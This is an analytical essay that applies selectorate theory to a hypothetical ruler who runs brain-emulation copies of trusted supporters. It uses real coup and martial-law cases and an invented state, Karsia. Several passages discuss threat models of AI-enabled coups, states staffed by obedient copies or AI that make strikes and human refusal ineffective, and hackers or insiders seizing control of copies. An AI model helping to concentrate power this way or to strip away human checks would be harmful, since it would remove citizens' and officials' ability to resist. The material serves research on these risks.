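# Selectorate theory applied to rulers who can copy their key supporters

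## Selectorate theory and the idea of copying a person

Selectorate theory explains what rulers do by whose support they need to stay in power. It holds that a ruler who needs the support of millions governs for millions, while one who needs only a few dozen people can pay them and neglect everyone else. Even harsh rulers have so far needed many people, including soldiers to hold the capital, officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep the power stations running. Brain emulation, which does not yet exist, would let computers run as many working copies of a particular person's brain as the hardware allowed. A ruler who once had to satisfy thousands could then run the state with copies of a few trusted experts, which raises the question of what would happen to everyone else.

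On a straightforward reading, selectorate theory predicts that a ruler who can copy his key supporters will be predatory, taking from the population to benefit himself and his backers, and will spend little on schools or courts. How far to trust this prediction depends on what it means to need someone and on what a copy of a person would be like.

### Whom a ruler has to satisfy

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the full theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) had already given the argument in words. *The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) condenses it for general readers into five rules for staying in power, starting with depending on as few people as possible and picking them from as large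 a pool as possible.

The selectorate is the part of a country's residents from which a ruler or a rival could draw the supporters needed to hold power. Under universal suffrage that means nearly every adult, even where the government rigs the elections. The selectorate can also be tiny. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recount that when Richard I of England died in 1199, the choice of a successor fell to 197 barons and the pope. The winning coalition is the group within the selectorate whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. Each member is an essential supporter, someone whose desertion to a rival could remove the ruler. The rival, or challenger, tries to take power by making those supporters a better offer.

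The selectorate can be much larger than the winning coalition. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a vote, but Saddam relied on the Republican Guard and his relatives to stay in power. Selectorate theory therefore classifies governments by the sizes of the two groups rather than by labels like "democracy" and "autocracy". Most democracies have large coalitions. Most autocracies have a small coalition within a large selectorate, while most monarchies and juntas have a small coalition within a small selectorate.

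An American presidential candidate needs a large coalition, which Smith estimated at about 35 million votes when he presented the book in 2011. His example of a small coalition was FIFA, world football's governing body, where 12 votes on the executive committee then decided who hosted the World Cup, an event with a budget of around $4 billion. Citing a BBC investigation, he put the usual bribe at about $800,000 a vote. Twelve such bribes total $9.6 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the budget. Divided among 35 million voters, that sum would give each person 27 cents, and the entire $4 billion would give each only $114.

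Most of the theory follows from that arithmetic. Rulers can reward supporters with private goods, which only coalition members receive, such as money, posts, contracts and a licence to be corrupt. Or they can provide public goods, which benefit everyone, such as peace, clean water, roads and the rule of law. Private goods can please twelve people cheaply but are impractical for pleasing 35 million, because each extra supporter reduces everyone's share. Extra supporters don't reduce the benefit of a road or an honest court in the same way. So a ruler with a large coalition gets more loyalty per dollar from public goods, whether or not he cares about the public, and people outside the coalition benefit too. If a ruler with a small coalition spends on the public at his supporters' expense, a challenger has a chance to win them over by promising them the money directly.

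The size of the selectorate matters for a different reason, which has to do with what happens after a betrayal. In the original model, as *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates it, the challenger must win over at least one member of the ruler's coalition, and if any member prefers the challenger's offer the ruler falls. A challenger can therefore promise a deserter a great deal. Once in power, though, he can rebuild his coalition from the whole selectorate, and he may leave out the very people who let him in. Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters. If the selectorate is the 198 electors of 1199, a deserter has about an even chance of a lasting place under the new ruler. If it is 100 million citizens, the chance is one in a million. (The model puts it at W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.)

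Supporters who are so easy to replace will accept less. In selectorate theory this is called the loyalty norm, and it explains why a nearly universal selectorate suited the Soviet leadership. Almost any citizen had a minute chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could always replace a disloyal member of the coalition. The ruler has to pay his supporters only a little more than the gamble of deserting him is worth to them. The revenue left over is discretionary, and he can spend it as he likes, on palaces or on hospitals.

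People in different positions therefore want different institutions. A ruler who cares only about staying in office would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, essential supporters prefer a weak loyalty norm, with either a small coalition in a small selectorate or a large coalition in a large one. Everyone else wants a large coalition. A technology that let a ruler shrink his coalition without shrinking the pool of replacements would give him what he wants and give most other people the opposite of what they want.

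Political scientists argue about how well selectorate theory works in practice. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory's use for autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts in countries where no formal institutions govern a change of ruler.

The idea that tyrants depend on surprisingly few people is much older than the model. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, a tract he wrote as a student around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie argued that the "secret of domination" lies in four or five people, perhaps six, who have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under those six, and the six hundred hand out provinces and finances to six thousand more. The chain continues down until it ties millions of people to the tyrant. La Boétie did not think guards kept tyrants in power, because more Roman emperors,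 he wrote, were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

In La Boétie's chain, the six at the top are useful to the tyrant because each of them brings hundreds of others, who also expect a share of the rewards. A bare count of supporters can hide this. If the six could fill the ranks below with copies of themselves, the tyrant would still need the six, but the six hundred and the six thousand would lose their leverage over him.

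### What a copy of a person would be

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model of a brain that works the way the brain does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the thing it models, while an emulation has to produce them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

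The distinction matters to a ruler because an imitation of a loyal general may be convincing in the situations its training data cover, but those are unlikely to include a coup. A good emulation would do in a coup what the general would have done. The person whose brain is scanned is the original, and each running instance of the emulation is a copy.

All copies of a supporter would begin alike. A ruler with one trusted finance official could have five hundred, each starting with the same training, memories and feelings about the ruler. This would save him the decades it takes to raise and train a human official, as well as the vetting. Without intervention, the copies would become less alike as they had different experiences. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects this divergence, but also sees pressures towards groups of related copies whose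 members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

An emulation is also a file that someone can store. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how this would preserve whole human minds, which people could later wake and consult about decisions nobody had foreseen. For a ruler, it might be more practical to use the stored file to restore an earlier version. If a copy turned sullen or began to ask questions, he could shut it down and restart from a version he had saved when he trusted it.

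Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that erasing every copy of a trained worker might be a great loss, but that erasing a copy made a few hours earlier would usually be a small one. The reviewer replies, "Really?", and a copy facing deletion might well share that doubt. How copies felt about deletion would directly affect their loyalty.

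Finally, copies could run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of emulations, Hanson imagines some that run a thousand times faster than a human and others a thousand times slower, with hardware costs roughly proportional to speed. A fast copy could read a ministry's entire correspondence overnight. Hanson assumes that the hardware can run emulations this fast, but the first generation might be far slower.

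None of these properties makes a copy loyal, because copying preserves whatever the original felt about the ruler, including any grudges, as well as the original's wish to be paid, respected and left alive. A ruler would gain a way to multiply loyalty that he had already found in someone.

### How far away copies are

Nobody has emulated a human brain or a mouse brain. Nobody has faithfully emulated the whole worm *C. elegans* either, though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram for about four decades.

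Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025. For the worm, researchers have models that include a body and an environment and reproduce some basic behaviours. For the adult fruit fly, they have complete, checked wiring diagrams, and models built on these have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish finely enough to see its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and are still checking the reconstruction. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest piece mapped in humans is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

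The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at the zebrafish price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The field is also small; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

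A wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a person, because it shows which neurons connect but mostly leaves out the chemistry that determines how strongly they affect one another. No one has yet recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution, so modellers have little data for estimating those strengths. Most models also hold the long-term strength of connections fixed. A human emulation built this way might make a poor official, because it could answer a question sensibly and then be unable to remember having answered it.

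The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are probably the hardest part of an emulation to get right, and they may be the most important part here. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all alter people's learning and mood. If the rules were slightly wrong, an emulation of the trusted general might therefore start with identical loyalties but become a rather different person over some weeks.

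Existing methods for mapping a brain at this resolution destroy it, since they work on slices of dead tissue. The person copied would therefore have to be dead already or willing to die. This limits which experts a ruler could copy, and at first he could not usually have both a general and the general's copies.

Running a copy would also be expensive. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a computer emulating it must keep the current state of each one in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks at this scale. A 2026 estimate that builds on their data puts the memory needed at between 1 and 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses a modeller can safely drop. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, holds 80 gigabytes, so a single emulation running at human speed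 would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. At the usual rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, the copy would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional.

There would not be many copies, either. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, as one forecast had it, a ruler who commanded one per cent of them could run about 20 copies at 20,000 chips each. By the same estimate, copies on that hardware could run at up to about five times human speed, well short of Hanson's thousand. Twenty copies at that speed would do the work of a hundred people, fewer than most states need to run.

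These figures are rough and will soon be out of date. Chips are improving, and researchers might find a way to make an emulation much smaller, though nobody can say confidently how much smaller, or whether the compressed version would still be the same person a year later. Advanced AI could also speed up the research. Even so, growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would take six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year.

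Similar reasoning suggests that AI systems able to do most official work will arrive before emulations and cost far less to run. A ruler would then have little reason to copy a tax inspector. He would pay for a copy when he wanted a particular person, whose judgement he relied on or whose loyalty he had tested. The early copies, if they ever come, would probably sit near the top of the state, among la Boétie's six, with AI systems doing the work below them. Rulers with thousands of copied officials would come later, when copies cost less.

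### Who has joined the two ideas

The closest published link between selectorate theory and artificial supporters is a short passage in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress. Citing *The Logic of Political Survival*, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and who can abandon or overthrow a leader they dislike. They argue that a dictator would no longer depend on such people if AI that obeyed him could perform the key functions of the state. They later add that leaders could then rely on a much smaller coalition and hold on to the same values for a very long time.

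This applies the theory's central mechanism, a shrinking coalition, to a new cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention it as one danger on a long list and do not work out how it would affect public spending. The supporters they describe are also drones, robots and software, whereas a copying ruler would have people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues similarly that military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need to win over human supporters for a coup. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, address some of the same questions using a different theory, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only if the state is neither too strong nor too weak.

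Arguments about obedient AI apply only partly to copied people. An AI system successfully built to follow orders has nothing to bargain for, so under selectorate theory it would not count as a member of the coalition at all. A copy of a person has its own wants, so it could hold out for better treatment, consider a challenger's offer, or decide that the ruler had become someone the original would never have served.

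Writers on emulation have considered copies in government, but with other questions in mind. Shulman discusses what holds a group of copies together and what such a group could do, including as a workforce for a state. *Ideas wanted*, an appeal to an online forum from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises the question of what happens to "one person, one vote" when one person can become thousands. This is close to the question of how large a selectorate of copies is, but the appeal treats it as a problem for democracy. A ruler with no interest in elections would face it in another form.

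Nobody appears to have published a formal model of a ruler who can copy his supporters. Extensions of the 2003 model exist. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, for instance, deals with uncertainty among the elite of an authoritarian state, but its leader still draws a coalition from a larger pool of residents. Anyone who wants to apply the theory to copies has to adapt it, starting with the assumption that a hundred supporters are a hundred different people, each of whom might give a different answer to the same offer. This assumption is so natural that it needed little defense in the original theory.

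## Finding out whom a ruler cannot do without

An analyst has to find out which supporters the copies would replace before asking how many supporters a hundred copies amount to. Most of a state's workforce, meaning everyone who does the state's work, is outside the winning coalition, because the ruler does not need to keep them happy.

### Workers and supporters

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a test for distinguishing essential supporters from those who are merely useful. If some of a ruler's supporters defect to a rival and he can't replace them quickly, he falls. Anyone he can replace in time is not essential, however useful they are. They argue that King Leopold's coalition in the Congo was the Force Publique, the small armed force that kept his regime of plunder going. The people whose labour made him rich were not part of the coalition.

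*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out in full a later version of the model, which adds a second condition that the challenger must also assemble a winning coalition of his own. A ruler whose supporters have left can survive if nobody else has gathered enough of them.

Two groups deserted Hugo Chávez in Venezuela within a year. On 11 April 2002 he ordered the army to carry out Plan Ávila, a contingency plan for keeping public order, against a large protest. The high command refused and demanded his resignation, and the military arrested him. Pedro Carmona took his place but could not keep the support of enough of the army, and loyal officers and supporters brought Chávez back on 13 April. In December a strike hit PDVSA, the state oil company. The strike lasted until February, the government fired more than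 18,000 PDVSA employees, and Chávez stayed in office. By the test above, the generals were essential supporters and the oil workers were not, even though PDVSA provided most of the country's export revenue.

Large numbers of ordinary workers can still matter if they act together. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with the help of a naval brigade. Kapp could have managed without any particular typist or tram driver, but he couldn't replace all of them at once, and a general strike helped to end his government within five days.

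More often, a few leaders deliver the support of many people. In many Indian constituencies, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy the patrons rather than the voters. They say the same of Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago. In a talk at Harvard, Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita also said that a winning coalition can consist of blocs. Union leaders, ministers and garrison commanders can deliver blocs of a state's workforce in the same way.

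Replacing a million clerks with copies shrinks the coalition only if those clerks, together or through their leaders, could have brought the ruler down. If they couldn't, he saves on wages and depends on the same people as before.

### Who can stop the state today

The 2002 model gives every supporter equal weight, which fits voters better than generals and tax collectors, who matter because of what they can withhold. A practical way to identify a ruler's essential supporters is therefore to list the functions he needs others to perform and ask who could stop each one or make it available to a rival.

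South Korea has an unusually detailed record of officials resisting a ruler's orders. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) lists officials who refused, delayed or quietly ignored what he wanted. The army's helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would give him a clear reason for the flight, and his refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who was under orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops not to cross the bridge that led there. Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote at 01:02 for an end to martial law.

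Neither colonel could have removed the president alone, and neither was backing a rival. Each could block one task on one night, which is less than selectorate theory requires of an essential supporter. But the delay helped the Assembly to act, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection, a judgment that both sides have appealed, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Few people drawing up a list of Yoon's key supporters beforehand would have included the officer in charge of the airspace. In an autocracy without a published chain of command, the list would be even harder to draw up, which is part of the complaint in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*

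Copies of a more obedient officer would probably have let the helicopters through at the first request. Copies could plan an operation or fly a drone, but they have no bodies, so holding a street would take robots or human soldiers. A ruler might not need many of either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Putting copies in command of a small force around the capital could therefore free a ruler from depending on most of his generals, provided the remaining human battalions were too weak or too far away to help a rival.

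Police chiefs can also comply with one order and stall on the next. Yoon ordered Cho Ji-ho, the head of the national police, to arrest lawmakers, and Cho also received a list of politicians, journalists and judges to locate. According to Won, Cho sent officers to the Assembly but did not help arrest the lawmakers or locate the people on the list. The court still sentenced him to 12 years for his part in the insurrection. Copies would be well suited to the part of police work that involves watching cameras and reading messages, but someone would still have to make the arrests.

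Administrative officials usually resist a ruler by delaying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, observes that officials use some judgement in applying even rigid laws, and argues that this keeps institutions at least partly tied to human needs. That discretion can soften a bad policy, but it seldom threatens a ruler. Only one South Korean civil servant resigned during the martial law, according to The Star's *How South Korea's brief martial law upended lives* (2025).

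The officials who made a difference held posts that an order had to pass through. Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the military's counterintelligence command, and all six of her colleagues in the legal office objected to a search of the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps reported that an order to the corps was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, while other corps did. Replacing such lawyers with copies of an obliging one would remove this obstacle from every office at once. It would shrink the coalition only if the lawyers replaced could have brought the ruler down, and few lawyers have that power.

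An intelligence service can withhold what it knows, leak it or take it to a rival. Yoon telephoned the deputy head of his intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, to order help with the arrests, and Hong did nothing. Copies on the ruler's own machines would find it hard to leak, because the operators would control whom they could contact. But they might not keep him well informed. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes rulers who restrict the media even when this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. If a ruler's several hundred analysts were all copies of one person, they would also share that person's blind spots.

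To keep revenue coming in, a ruler needs the cooperation of anyone who can stop production for longer than the ruler's money lasts. Venezuelan oil workers tried to do this and failed. Copies could do an oil company's geology and accounting, but they would need robots to do the drilling. If the revenue comes from taxing millions of people, the ruler still needs those taxpayers even after copying the tax inspectors.

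Copying would help a ruler most with technical expertise. Egorov and Sonin discuss why dictators often hire loyalists for posts that require competence. A ruler who could copy people would need to find only one engineer who was both loyal and good. Copies of such an engineer could have helped Venezuela in March 2019, when a nationwide blackout lasted up to a week. Experts blamed poor maintenance and the emigration of skilled staff, while Nicolás Maduro's government blamed sabotage. But Maduro stayed in power despite the blackout, so copied engineers would have improved the electricity supply without much changing whom he had to please.

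### A state staffed by copies

Shulman imagines copies taking over nearly all of these functions. Whoever controlled an emulation's stored file could run test copies, examine their psychology exhaustively, and monitor their software as they responded to staged situations. Copies of a candidate for general, for example, could go through a hundred staged coups before he was given command of an army.

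In Shulman's account, once the tests had identified a trustworthy version, the controller could copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that shared one outlook. Fresh copies would replace the old ones after a short period of work, before their views could drift. There might be one official for each of the country's other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance.

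Shulman writes that such a state could prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, enforce rules on how people copy emulations and experiment on them, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He adds that two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect both territories, with each member able to alert the world to a breach of the treaty. The outcome for a country would depend on whom it copied and who gave the orders.

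Shulman's account relies on copies that accept deletion for the sake of the group. He thinks some people already hold views that would allow this. An example is a soldier willing to die for her country, who would do it any number of times if other copies carried on her life. A ruler would have to find someone like her who was also loyal to him.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups that a ruler could keep replacing people with loyal AI after the coup. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, since AI could do the strikers' work. The three writers add that someone who seized power with human help could later replace all of those helpers, even his closest allies, and then act as he liked.

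This would make it hard to recruit for a coup. A supporter who deserts the present ruler normally risks being left out by the new one, and exclusion is nearly certain if the new ruler will soon need nobody. Supporters who expected this might stay with the present ruler, unless they suspected that he also planned to do without them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat power as spread across everyone who works for the state. Selectorate theory counts only the supporters a ruler cannot do without. By that stricter test, most of those workers had little power over the ruler to lose, except in rare cases like the strike against Kapp. A copied finance minister, unlike an obedient AI system, might reasonably wonder about his own future after watching the ruler discard every other minister.

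### The people copying makes essential

Copies would run on machines, and the ruler would come to depend on the people who controlled those machines:

- Data-centre staff could shut down every copy in the building within minutes.
- Power engineers could do the same by cutting the supply, once the backup generators ran out of fuel.
- Chip suppliers could refuse to sell replacements. This would work slowly, because the chips already installed would go on running.
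- Holders of the scan files and access keys could start, stop or alter copies, and could change whose orders reached them.
- Security staff could let an outsider do any of this.

Maduro still had his soldiers and police during Venezuela's 2019 blackout, but a ruler whose police ran on computers could lose them on the first night of a similar blackout.

Direct access to the hardware would also give people power over the copies. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson expects that they could read the surface of an emulation's mind and end any copy on the machine. He doubts that this would add much to what a government could already do by listening to everything people say and controlling their news and education. Rebels could talk indirectly, and lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them. In a state run by copies, some of those enforcers would operate the machines, so the ruler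 could control his copies only as well as he controlled the operators.

Hanson also expects emulations to do most of the work of building computers and supplying them with energy and cooling. Human technicians would then lose their veto. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of bargaining between people and AI, suggests that they might keep it for a long time. In the model, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not share its goals. The rest of the population lacks this leverage. Operators who alone could keep a ruler's copies running would be in much the same position as the elite, although the model is not about rulers.

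A supporter who controls something the ruler needs is still dispensable if the ruler can get it elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the US Department of War from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Firstpost reports that the department designated the company a supply chain risk and that within hours OpenAI had reached its own agreement, with similar limits on paper. Anthropic could withhold only its own models, so the department could still get AI from another company. The department still depended on a supplier, however, because OpenAI kept control of the safety layers.

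Operators could also hand the state to someone else. A general who deserts brings only the troops who will follow him, but a deserter with the access keys might bring a challenger the army, the police and the ministries at once, which would meet both conditions of the 2002 model. A ruler could protect himself against a strike by giving spare keys to several people, but each of them could then sell a key to a challenger.

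A hacker might do this without a deserter's help. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can effectively enforce their rights over processor time, but more destabilising for geopolitics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively consider the more secure case likelier.

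This balance would determine how many people a ruler with copied officials had to fear. If the machines running the copies were secure, he would have to fear a few insiders, but otherwise a foreign agency could challenge him without winning over any supporters. Forethought warns that military AI systems built with the same techniques and software could share vulnerabilities, so one flaw might expose many of them. Copies running on identical software would have the same weakness.

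### Before and after in one invented state

Karsia is an imaginary country whose state employs 500,000 people. Its president relies on forty of them: twenty commanders of units near the capital, five police chiefs, ten provincial governors, three intelligence chiefs, and the director and union leader of the copper mine that funds the state. For simplicity, we assume that any one of the forty could bring him down by defecting to a rival. Karsia's engineers are not on the list because the army could keep the electricity running, if poorly, without them.

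The president then copies a general, a detective, an administrator and an intelligence analyst, and runs the copies on hardware much cheaper than today's. The general's copies fly armed drones, and the detective's copies watch the cameras. The administrator's copies run the ministries and provinces and report directly to the president. The table counts only humans and leaves aside how many supporters the copies count as.

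| Function | Workers before | Workers after | Essential supporters before | Essential supporters after |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Armed force | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 commanders | 2 heads of drone depots |
| Policing | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5 chiefs | 1 commander of the arrest squads |
| Administration | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10 governors | None |
| Information | 8,000 | 0 | 3 intelligence chiefs | None |
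| Revenue | 12,000 | 12,000 | Mine director and union leader | Mine director and union leader |
| Technical expertise | 30,000 | 30,000 | None | None |
| Running the copies | 0 | 3,000 | None | 8 operators |
| Total | 500,000 | 100,000 | 40 | 13 |

The eight operators are three data-centre managers, the manager of the power station that supplies the data centres, two people with access keys and two heads of security. Karsia's foreign chip supplier is not on the list because the president has stored enough spare chips to give him time to find another supplier.

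Karsia's workforce has fallen by four fifths and the human part of its coalition by about two thirds, but the two changes are largely unrelated. The largest cut, in administration, put 270,000 people out of work but removed no one from the coalition. The ten governors dropped out because the copies in their provinces answered to the president instead of to them. If he had copied only the clerks and left the governors in charge, he would still have needed all forty of his old supporters. If he also couldn't have survived a halt in the ministries, he would have needed the eight operators too, for a coalition of 48.

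The president had neglected nearly all of his half a million employees for years, so he did not depend on their support. Counting them as coalition members is a common error, and it would wrongly suggest that copying freed him from the need to satisfy 400,000 people. Another common error is to leave out the eight operators, who could switch off his government or deliver it to a rival. That would put his new coalition at five people instead of thirteen.

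## Counting copies as supporters

Karsia's president ended up with thirteen indispensable human supporters, along with copies of a general, a detective, an administrator and an intelligence analyst. Whether the copies belong in his winning coalition depends on what selectorate theory counts as a supporter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define both the selectorate and the winning coalition as sets of people. They had no reason to explain when two supporters count as separate people, because everyone they studied had one body and one life.

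### Three counting rules

An analyst could count by running copy, by original or by independent decision.

Counting by running copy treats every instance of an emulation as a separate supporter, because each has its own experiences and can object for itself. Counting by original treats all the general's copies as one supporter, however many are running. Counting by independent decision counts the separate choices to stay or desert, whoever makes them, that could go different ways and would make a difference to the ruler. By this method, a thousand copies that always choose alike count as one supporter, or as none if they can't desert or the ruler can replace any that do. If experience has split them into a loyal camp and a resentful one, they count as two.

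Suppose that Karsia has 10 million adult citizens and 100,000 running copies of the four originals. The rules give very different pictures of the same state:

| Counting rule | Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | W/S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before copying | 40 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| By running copy | 100,013 | 10,100,000 | 1 in 101 |
| By original | 17 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 588,000 |
| By independent decision, if each original's copies stand together and the president needs them | 17 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 588,000 |
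| By independent decision, if he can replace any copy | 13 | about 10,000,000 | 1 in 769,000 |

If each running copy counts as a supporter, the coalition becomes 2,500 times as large, and selectorate theory would predict a shift towards public goods. That prediction would make sense only if the president needed the goodwill of each copy separately, but he made the copies to avoid needing anyone's goodwill.

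Other writers have wanted to count copies for moral reasons. In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes wondered whether a group of copies should count as one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately because he expected them to diverge quickly. In the essay *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley prefers to count by original, with all the copies sharing one vote. Selectorate theory is about what copies could do to a ruler rather than what they deserve, and a copy could have all the moral claims of a person but no power. Counting by independent decision therefore fits the theory best, and the other two rules are shortcuts that sometimes give the same number.

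The selectorate is harder to count than the coalition. In the theory, the ratio of coalition to selectorate (W/S) represents a deserter's chance of keeping a place under the next ruler, and for a copy that chance depends on which copies it regards as itself. A challenger who wins will need a general, and may well run a copy of the same one from the stored file. A copy that regards any later copy as itself would therefore see a good chance of keeping its place, while one that cares only about its own survival would be one candidate among thousands, and the new ruler might start a fresh copy instead.

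People disagree about which attitude is right. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A ruler who wanted his copies to feel replaceable would choose originals who think the traveller dies, but their copies would also resent deletion most.

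### Replaceable copies, scarce originals and copies of the ruler

In the simplest case, the ruler's copies are obedient and interchangeable. If one of the detective's copies stops watching its cameras, an operator shuts it down and starts another. No copy is essential, so a hundred thousand of them add nothing to the coalition. The president still needs the operators and has to keep the stored file safe.

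This assumes that the next copy will do the work. Suppose only two programmers understand the software controlling Karsia's drones, and copies of both maintain it. If one programmer's copies stop work over a broken promise, another copy will have the same complaint. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, and to negotiate over work and take part in politics as a unit. If the programmers' clans behave like this, the president has two more essential supporters, one for each clan.

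The two programmers could ask for a great deal. Any challenger would need them too, so they have little fear that a new ruler would leave them out. Among people with their skills, the coalition is as large as the pool, which produces the weak loyalty norm that essential supporters prefer. Counting supporters alone would treat these programmers the same as two human commanders whom a new ruler could replace from a large officer corps.

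The strength of a clan of copies depends on its members staying united. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. If a programmer's copies quarrelled, the president could run only the agreeable ones, and the clan would lose its hold over him. He might also set clans against each other. *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) analyses how parties win support even from voters who dislike their policies, by making each group's rewards depend on how strongly it backs them. The president could apply the same method to copies by giving extra running time to the clan most loyal to him, although this would also give the members of each clan a reason to act together.

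A third kind of ruler would staff the state with copies of himself. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson gives a commercial version. An emulation called John Smith wants 10,000 employees, each of whom costs $1 a year in hardware but has a legal wage of $100 a year. Paying the legal wage would cost him $1,000,000 a year. Using 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and Hanson presumes that the copies wouldn't complain.

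A president might likewise hope that all his copies would regard his rule as their own. If they did, they would add nothing to his coalition, and only the humans he still depended on would count. Counting each running copy separately would make this coalition look very broad, even though every copy in it was the same man.

But the copies would also begin with his ambition and his memories of holding office. Once they held different jobs, the one commanding the drones might wonder why someone else was president. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace him. A copy of the dictator would have unusual advantages in a coup because it would know his secrets and his manner. It could also pass for him afterwards, so the public might never learn of the coup.

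A president could try to settle beforehand which copy would be in charge. Shulman notes that someone who cares equally about two future copies of himself would want them to care equally about each other, and might use training to make them do so. The president would also know better than anyone whether he kept his agreements. If he had reached office by betraying his predecessor, any copy in an important post might challenge him. His copies would also have only his skills, so he would still need someone else to maintain the drones.

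### Whether a copy can desert

A human general can desert by taking his troops to the other side, but a copy runs on the ruler's machines, where operators can read its messages and switch it off. One commenter on Dearnaley's essay says that troublemakers could be switched off or copied less often.

That would work if the ruler noticed in time. A copy can desert only if it controls something important for longer than the ruler takes to detect the problem and replace the copy. Ignoring a face on a camera for one minute does him little harm, but a minute might be enough for a copy directing armed drones above the palace. A copy could also keep obeying until a challenger arrived and then do nothing. Rulers have overestimated obedience before, including those who lost power to their own slave soldiers.

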